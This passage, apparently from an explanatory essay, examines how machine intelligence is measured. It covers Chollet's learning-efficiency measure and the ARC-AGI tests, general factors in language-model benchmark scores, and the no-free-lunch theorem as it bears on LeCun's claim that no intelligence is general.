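| A, if it had studied similar mushrooms before | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 | Equal |

A and B would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure A is about 500 times as efficient. If A had previously studied similar mushrooms, and so began with knowledge worth 10,000 examples, that advantage disappears. In the full formula A could even fall behind B, because earlier study can also reduce the generalisation difficulty. The claim that a system learned something from ten examples therefore means little unless we know what it knew beforehand.

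Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill on the same tasks. For comparisons with people, he suggests tasks that need only the knowledge people seem to be born with. He bases his list of that knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to the theory, infants already expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some objects to pursue goals, and have a basic grasp of small numbers, shapes and distances.

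This makes human beings the reference point, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid. Chollet thinks this is unavoidable because people currently know how to assess only tasks relevant to humans. The examiner's choice of ω has the same effect, since a task with a value of zero drops out of the measure.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published his definition together with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test and its successors and offers prizes for solving them.

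Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, followed by a new input. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the missing output. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch, and in another, the goal is to complete a symmetrical pattern. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, and Chollet allowed three attempts. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. He expected a typical person to solve most of them without practice, and people recruited online later averaged about 64 per cent on one set.

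ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but needs longer chains of reasoning, often with several rules at once. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that more than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, which let the designers ensure that humans could solve every one. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. A human score of 100 per cent here means that some people could solve each puzzle, not that each person solved them all.

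ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to show how the game works, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games in which a program pressing buttons at random could get past any level after the first.

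External testers played each game before the foundation accepted it, and the foundation reports that humans can solve all of them. Most games take people a few minutes. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline, and time spent thinking between actions does not affect it. An AI system beats the test if it uses actions at least as efficiently as humans do, averaged over all the private games, which it has never seen. Actions are a rough substitute for Chollet's "experience", because each one gives the player a little more information about the game.

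### How the scores rose

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5 per cent, with a model that continued training during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5 per cent. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used about $3,000 of computing per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person, so whether it had matched people depended on whether cost was taken into account.

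ARC-AGI-2 brought scores down again, but only briefly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. Competition entries have to run on very limited hardware, and larger systems were already doing better. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that in December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles, for under $8 each, by building on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four competition teams had passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 per cent.

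The leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026. The following percentage scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page for autumn 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
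| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 17 October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |

The last two models score close to the leaders on the oldest test but far below them on the newest, so a high score on the puzzles is a poor predictor of results on the games. Part of the gap may come from the harness, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model remembers between moves.

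OpenAI raised this problem in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair.

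ARC Prize now also reports results with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves a model's reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 scores 100 per cent with the adapter. The standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to carry forward. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scores 70.3 per cent on it, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which leads with 81.2 per cent. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

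In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would count the harness as part of the system, because developers often don't disclose where the model ends and the harness begins. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent with the adapter in September, for about $19,000 of computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. On the standard harness, the test cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $48,000 at the medium one, because the model needed fewer actions when it reasoned more.

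### Whether the scores measure learning

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, so he advised against tasks for which developers could generate new examples at will. Yet developers seem to have done just that with the first two ARC-AGI tests. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. A new puzzle will then resemble something from training, so the model has less to learn during the test.

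The foundation believes that leading models had such training, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, which reach a model as grids of numbers. The foundation's instructions did not include the test's name or which number stands for which colour, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but it does not show how much of its score came from practice.

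ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for, because its private games are meant to differ from the public ones. Even so, the best score rose from below 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months. Developers can also build their own games for training, so the score alone doesn't show whether a system is better at learning or was better prepared.

There is some evidence that AI systems can learn during the test itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. Its agents try short bursts of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. Frieder did not train the underlying model on the test games, so anything it learned about a particular game came from playing it. However, much of its general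 skill at playing unfamiliar games may have come from its training.

Priors are easiest to count when a system has few of them. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's formula might rank this model above a large one with twice its score, because it started with so little. But Vakde's design choices, such as encoding how cells relate in space, are also priors, and nobody has measured them in bits.

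The calculation is impractical for a large language model. Its developers trained it on much of the internet, but the formula counts only the data relevant to the task, and no one knows how to identify that data among trillions of words. People's priors are just as hard to measure. The result also depends on whether the examiner assesses the training procedure or, as ARC-AGI-3 does, the finished model. The training procedure needs far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, while the finished model may need only a few dozen moves to understand a new game.

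The foundation behind the ARC tests says openly that it keeps changing them to measure the remaining gap between AI and humans, which critics sometimes call moving the goalposts. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and is meant to require new ideas. Replacing the tests is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but beating any one version can't establish that a system learns as well as people do in general. It shows only that designers must look elsewhere for a task that the system learns less well than people do. Low scores also need careful interpretation, as GPT-5.6 Sol's result showed.

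A more basic doubt is whether learning efficiency should be called intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. Burnell and colleagues avoid choosing between learning and problem solving by listing them as separate abilities, each with its own tests.

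Many users have no reason to care how a system acquired its skill. A hospital that wants a program to read chest X-rays needs accurate readings, whether the program trained on a thousand images or a hundred million. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the specified task is all anyone wants done. Learning efficiency starts to matter if the hospital buys a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease appears, because the program then has to handle cases its developers did not prepare it for.

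### Superhuman skill and superhuman learning

A system can therefore exceed humans in skill while learning less efficiently than they do. GPT-5.6 Sol was in roughly this position in July 2026. It had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Yet it scored less than 10% on the official harness in games that untrained people work out in minutes. Part of that shortfall came from the harness, since the model scored higher with OpenAI's settings.

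By autumn the comparison had changed, at least for the finished models. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on almost every level, so it is fair to call it superhuman at learning this kind of game if we compare it with that tester and count only actions. The ARC-AGI scores do not show whether it is still superhuman when its training also counts as experience. Someone deciding whether to trust a system with unfamiliar work can mostly ignore that question, because the training is already over. It matters more to researchers who want to know whether machines learn from as little experience as children do, and to developers in fields where training data is scarce.

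## Whether test scores point to one general ability

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both reduce a system's results on many tasks to one number. An average like this describes a single ability only if the results have something in common. Nobody would learn much, for example, from the average of a person's height, savings and shoe size. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether mental abilities correlate strongly enough for one number to describe them, and researchers have recently started asking the same about language models.

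### Spearman's finding

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman measured how finely people could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. People who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Spearman concluded that a single general ability, which psychologists now call g, contributed to all of them.

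Later researchers found the same pattern with many kinds of test and in many cultures. People with good verbal skills tend to be better than average at spatial puzzles, remembering things and working quickly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between two mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, a positive manifold. Some correlations could have been negative, since time spent on music is time not spent on algebra.

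### How to extract a general factor

A general factor summarises these correlations by giving each person one score. The simplest way to find it is principal component analysis. The researcher first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives k tests a total variance of k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between people, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Its variance divided by k is the share of the total variance that it explains.

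If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test adds 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds r. Making the squared weights add up to 1 divides this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The share explained is therefore:

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

For five tests that all correlate at 0.5, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests with the same correlations would give 55 per cent, and even five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent. Factor analysis, a related method, leaves out variance that is unique to each test, such as the effect of lucky guesses. It would give 50 per cent for the same five correlated tests. Percentages from studies that use different methods or numbers of tests are therefore not directly comparable.

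The share describes differences between test-takers, not how well they do. If everyone's score on every test rose by ten points, the correlations would stay the same. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer. AI systems could therefore show a strong general factor whether they were all far below human level or all far above it.

### Broad abilities below g

Some tests correlate more closely with each other than g alone would predict, so a single factor does not fully explain the scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model accounts for this by arranging abilities in three levels, with g at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and many narrow ones at the bottom. Researchers most often study seven of the broad abilities. A proposed score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, uses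 this model.

| Broad ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Finding the missing piece of an unfamiliar pattern |
| Learned knowledge | Defining words |
| Short-term memory | Repeating a string of digits |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind |
| Quantitative knowledge | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed | Telling apart two images shown very briefly |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a passage |

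Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so the difference between it and learned knowledge resembles Chollet's distinction between learning ability and skill. In people, fluid reasoning and learned knowledge are somewhat correlated, but a machine could have far more of one than the other.

### g as a summary and g as a cause

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. One is a statistical summary, the first component of a set of test scores. The other is a single mental capacity that causes the scores to correlate. A stock market index is like the first. It summarises share prices well, and they tend to rise and fall with it, but it doesn't cause them to move.

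The summary, g, is useful and stable. It predicts job performance, education and health, and people's g scores from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. An accident of one test would be unlikely to produce these results. But they do not prove that g is a cause, because a good summary of many separate abilities could also predict well. Proposed causes include Spearman's "mental energy", the efficiency of nerve cells, and a network linking the front of the brain with regions further back.

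In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that doesn't require a general ability. He proposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 500 chosen at random, any two tests will share about 250, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Five such tests would give a first component that accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

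Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities reinforce one another during development. A child who reasons well can work out what new words mean, and knowing more words helps the child follow more explanations, which gives more practice at reasoning. Abilities that began separately would then be correlated by adulthood.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway argued in 2016 that test scores correlate because the tests require overlapping mental processes. A vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle, for example, both require attention and the ability to keep several things in mind. Their theory resembles Thomson's, but they attribute the overlap mainly to processes that control attention and memory, not to a random sample of elements. These processes can limit performance on many tests without being a single ability.

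Each of these theories can produce the same table of correlations, so the table can't show which is right, but experiments might. If abilities reinforce one another, extra vocabulary lessons at age six should later improve some other skills too, whereas if Thomson was right, the lessons should help only with tests that use the same elements.

### General factors in language models

Language models suit this kind of research because hundreds of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors were positively correlated with each other, and with so few language models, the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

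Ilić and Gignac used far more models. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. All 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73. A general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

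Part of this difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, too many for a person to answer without tiring, and chance affects scores less on longer tests. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test battery, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four of the CHC model's broad abilities below the general factor, but that model did not fit. They found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. They also left open whether the general factor was intelligence or achievement, meaning skills and knowledge that the AI models had acquired in training. Gignac had earlier argued that achievement was the better description, because an intelligence test requires problems that are new to the test-taker. Most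 of these benchmarks were public, and correlations alone can't distinguish answers a model worked out from those it had effectively learned.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed newer data on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. This is higher than Ilić and Gignac's 66 per cent, but it isn't evidence that models became more general, because their method assigned some of the variance to a second factor. A single factor fitted to tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would explain about 73 per cent.

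A general factor also appears in *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity in six domains, where it explained 81.5 per cent of the differences between 83 models. The factor remained after the researchers removed the part of the scores that a test of letter-string analogies could predict, so they concluded that creativity is not just general reasoning. But one analogy test is a narrow measure of general reasoning, so the factor may still be largely the same one found in other benchmarks.

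### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as developers build models in new ways. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models. Krakauer then left out the science benchmark and analysed each period separately. The formula for equal correlations gives values close to the reported shares in every period except the last.

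| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the fall to a change among developers, who had all been building larger models with more data and then began to specialise.

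The last figure comes from only four models, so it can't support much. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real link between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor in this period. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent on all five benchmarks is better evidence because each period contains seven models, though seven is still few.

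Correlations can also weaken because tests have become too easy. Once the best models score near 100 per cent on school arithmetic, the remaining differences between their scores are small and come more from chance or errors in the answer key. The average correlation would then fall even if the models were as general as before. Harder benchmarks would help distinguish this effect from specialisation.

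When Krakauer also subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction produces most of the effect. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones elsewhere. With equal weights and equal variances, the average correlation would be exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests at least two groups of skills below the general factor.

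### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which is enough to produce a positive manifold. Spearman warned of the equivalent problem in people, writing that mixing "people in disparate ages" could ruin the results. Among the village children in his study, those aged five to seven could tell two notes apart only when they differed by about 40 vibrations a second, while those aged ten to fourteen needed a difference of only six or seven. In a group of all ages, skill at telling notes apart would therefore correlate with vocabulary, arithmetic and even shoe size, because all of these increase as children grow.

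In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. If it accounted for 60 per cent in all five and nothing else connected them, every pair would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would explain 68 per cent of the total variance, more than is usual in people. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. All the correlations remained positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore inflates the factor but does not fully explain it.

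Models released at the same time still differ in size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) they contain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor in earlier studies is mainly a proxy for size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The largest of five factors accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the five explained together, and model size predicted about 47 per cent of the differences in scores on that factor. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, three smaller factors replace it, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variance.

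The preferred analysis also added the assumption that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. An analysis with the curve but without size gives almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the large factor seems to disappear because of the curve, not because Kearns took size into account. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people.

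Even a perfect correlation between the factor and model size would not show whether larger models have more of one general ability or are better at hundreds of separate skills because they have more room for each. The scores would look the same in both cases.

Training data could also make scores on otherwise separate skills correlate. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text that cover history, law and medicine. A model that has absorbed more of this text will know more about all three. This explanation resembles Thomson's, with pieces of text in place of his mental elements. In Ilić and Gignac's study, scores on three groups of questions, on subjects as different as ethics, health and marketing, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

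Many models are also modified copies of a few originals, so they aren't independent as 591 randomly chosen people would be. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but this could miss descendants of the same model that have very different names. They got similar results from three samples filtered in different ways, which is somewhat reassuring, although all three came from the same leaderboard.

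Finally, developers know the main benchmarks and try to do well on them. A developer with a large budget can prepare its model for all of them, while one with a small budget may prepare for none. Scores on different benchmarks would then rise together even if preparing for one benchmark didn't help with any other.

One way to check whether scores reflect shared abilities is to predict results on a task left out of the analysis. Kearns estimated each model's abilities from 18 of the 19 puzzle sets and used them to predict its score on the remaining one. For the highest-scoring fifth of models, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 using model size alone. Scores on different puzzles therefore have something in common that model size does not explain. But all 19 sets are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark, so this does not show that the same abilities extend to very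 different work.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Before interpreting a factor, researchers need to know what the tests behind it measure. A construct is something psychologists cannot observe directly, such as mathematical ability, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. Kearns explains that this requires tests of the same construct to correlate with each other (convergent validity), and to do so more strongly than they correlate with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicts its score on a history quiz as well as it predicts its score on a second mathematics benchmark, there is little evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

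HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's study, fails these conditions as a test of fluid reasoning. In each question, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Ilić and Gignac grouped HellaSwag with two sets of mathematics problems, but it correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.58. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at 0.83 to 0.86 with the three groups of knowledge questions. In these models, HellaSwag therefore measured something much closer to reading and knowledge than to the reasoning in the mathematics problems.

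Human tests also assume an adult human test-taker, as Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. The tests tend to be short and widely published, so a model's training data may include the questions or close copies. Even without such contamination, the same score can reflect different abilities in people and models. For example, repeating a string of digits is a good test of short-term memory in people because most can hold only a few digits in mind. A language model still has the whole string in its input when it answers, so its score would reflect copying rather than memory.

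Haznitrama and colleagues evaluated ten models from 2025 on versions of three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid returning to boxes that cannot contain any. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their past moves, so their main difficulty was remembering those moves. The models could always see this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw only pictures of the boxes. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the pictures.

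Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember what has happened, while models struggle to use information they already have. GPT-5's improvement also fits a simpler explanation, that the model had trouble reading the pictures. Either way, the test measured something different in models than in people.

Models and people also often differed in which versions of the tests they found hard. For eight of the ten models, the versions that were harder for people did not tend to be harder for the model. The exceptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. Both were among the strongest models in the study, which suggests that the difference may shrink as models improve. These comparisons are rough, because only nine to eleven people took each test.

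The tests also give mixed evidence about how far the general factor extends. A model's average score on all three correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, which is strong even for a sample of ten models. But scores on the picture puzzles alone, a classic measure of fluid reasoning in people, had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09), so that average was a poor guide to how well these models reasoned about images.

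This limits what a human-style score can mean for a machine. An employer who tests job applicants' reasoning can assume that they can also recognise a staircase and follow a conversation. Prunty and colleagues argue that nobody can assume such a common foundation in AI systems. If a model scored an IQ of 150, the score would correctly rank it above most people on those questions, but it would not show that the model had the other abilities that people with that score usually have, because the evidence that those abilities go together comes from people.

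## Whether any intelligence is general

A general factor can only reflect the tests that researchers include, and researchers include tests that people can do. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Chollet's explanation that a question no human could answer would be pointless on an intelligence test. One ability could therefore contribute to every human test score and still be useless for other problems. The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further and argues that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. He bases this partly on a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

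### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods of searching for a good solution by trying candidates one at a time. Their theorem uses four definitions:

- There is a finite set X of points to try, and each has one of a finite set Y of values.
- A problem is a function f that gives every point a value. "All possible problems" means every such function.
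- A search method chooses its next point using only the points it has already tried and the values it found there. It never tries a point twice.
- Performance after m tries depends only on the values found, in order. Computing time does not count.

For any two methods a and b, any number of tries m and any sequence of values d, the theorem states:

Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, b)

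Here P is the probability that a method finds exactly the values d when it searches f. The sum gives every function the same weight, so all methods, including one that picks points at random, have the same average performance over all possible problems, however one scores the values.

For example, suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, either contains a prize or doesn't, which gives eight possible functions. A searcher may open two boxes. The fixed method opens A and then B. The adaptive method opens C, then B if C had a prize or A if it didn't.

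| Boxes with a prize | Prizes found by the fixed method | Prizes found by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

Both methods find no prizes in two of the functions, one prize in four and two prizes in two. Reacting to the contents of C doesn't help, because C has a prize in four of the functions, and B has one in two of those four. The same is true of every pair of boxes. When all functions count equally, a searcher can't use the values it has seen to predict the values it hasn't.

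Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a formula for how long such a search takes. If n of N points are good solutions, every method needs (N + 1) ÷ (n + 1) tries on average to find one. For one prize hidden among 999 boxes, that is 500 tries.

### From the theorem to the denial of general intelligence

LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss what follows for the human mind. LeCun's argument has roughly these steps:

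1. No method is best on all problems, because all methods do equally well on average.
2. A mind that does well on some problems must therefore do badly on others.
3. Evolution fitted the human mind to the problems that mattered for human survival.
4. Human intelligence is therefore specialised.
5. People use "general intelligence" to mean the human kind, so the term names nothing that exists.

As evidence that human intelligence is specialised, LeCun mentions that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He still has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because using it requires no assumption about how general human intelligence is.

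### Which problems go into the average

Nobody disputes the theorem, but it averages over all possible problems, and almost all of them have no pattern. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to assign yes or no to a thousand points. Fewer than 2<sup>901</sup> programs are 900 bits long or shorter, so fewer than one function in 10<sup>29</sup> has a description at least a tenth shorter than the full list of its answers. In the rest, there is almost nothing to learn. LeCun also observes that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, and he takes this as support for his view. But failing to predict random noise is a poor reason to call a mind specialised, since no other mind could do better.

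The problems people meet have structure. Suppose that boxes B and C either both contain a prize or are both empty. That leaves four of the eight functions. The fixed method still finds one prize on average, but the adaptive method now finds 1.25, because a prize in C guarantees another in B.

Igel and Toussaint show that, if the functions left after such a restriction are equally likely, the methods still tie if and only if swapping the contents of boxes always turns one of those functions into another in the same collection. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible collections of functions meet this condition. With ten boxes, 2,047 do, out of more than 10<sup>308</sup>. Realistic problems usually fail it because neighbouring points tend to have similar values. On a map of altitudes, for example, one step never leads from sea level to the top of Everest, but swapping points at random could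 put the two side by side. The tie also depends on the sets being finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) proves that, apart from a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers.

Knowing that a problem has structure is not enough to choose a search method. If B and C always differed instead of matching, the adaptive method would find only 0.75 prizes on average. Wolpert and Macready accept that no class of practical problems is spread evenly over all functions, and say they assumed an even spread for theoretical reasons. But they insist that a method is justified only if its designer knows the structure and uses it.

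Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates this with two scientists who test prediction methods on held-back data. The first keeps the most accurate method, and the second keeps the least accurate. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first. Wolpert points out that nobody would work like the second scientist, so everyone is relying on an assumption about which problems the world contains, even though nobody has managed to write it down.

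This weakens the first step of LeCun's argument considerably. Anyone who used the theorem's even average to deny that intelligence can be general would also have to deny that testing theories is better than ignoring the results. Once we assume the world has enough structure for science to work, the theorem no longer rules out one mind being better than another across the whole range of problems that science deals with.

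An AI that contains many algorithms and chooses between them is still subject to the theorem, although Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also denies that humans are general, suggests this design as another way around it. As Wolpert's scientists show, a rule for choosing between methods is itself a method, so the theorem applies to it too. Knowledge of the problems does help, whether a designer puts it into one algorithm or into the choice among many.

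### What evolution prepared people for

The claim that evolution specialised the human mind has better support. LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagines cutting the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun thinks that even an infant would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's visual area relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. This is a prediction from a thought experiment, but a plausible one. Specialisation here means that the visual system learns quickly because it is built for input with a particular structure, and would struggle without that structure.

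Chollet's examples, which Yampolskiy also quotes, are easier to check. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They also cannot picture shapes in four dimensions or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They can do the multiplication with pen and paper, so part of the disagreement depends on whether humans may use tools.

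People may not notice some of their limits. Yampolskiy lists tasks that AI systems could do by 2020, such as predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. These tasks are better evidence against human generality than any count of random functions, because they are useful problems with patterns that unaided people do not detect.

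But a mind that evolved to solve certain problems can also solve others. No ancestor of modern humans survived by doing algebra or designing aircraft. Abilities that evolved for other purposes also work on these tasks, partly because the tasks share structure with the problems those abilities evolved to solve. Yampolskiy cites an argument by Max Tegmark and colleagues that neural networks do well on natural data partly because the laws of physics favour simple patterns, such as ones in which only nearby things affect each other. Brains could do well on natural data for the same reason.

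Chess is also weaker evidence than LeCun suggests, because his argument confuses how many kinds of problem a mind can handle with how well it handles each. Humans lose to chess programs, so human skill at chess is far from the highest possible. But it is evidence of breadth that an ordinary person can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a sensible game, then do the same with draughts, which Deep Blue could not do.

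### General and universal intelligence

LeCun's view led to a public argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

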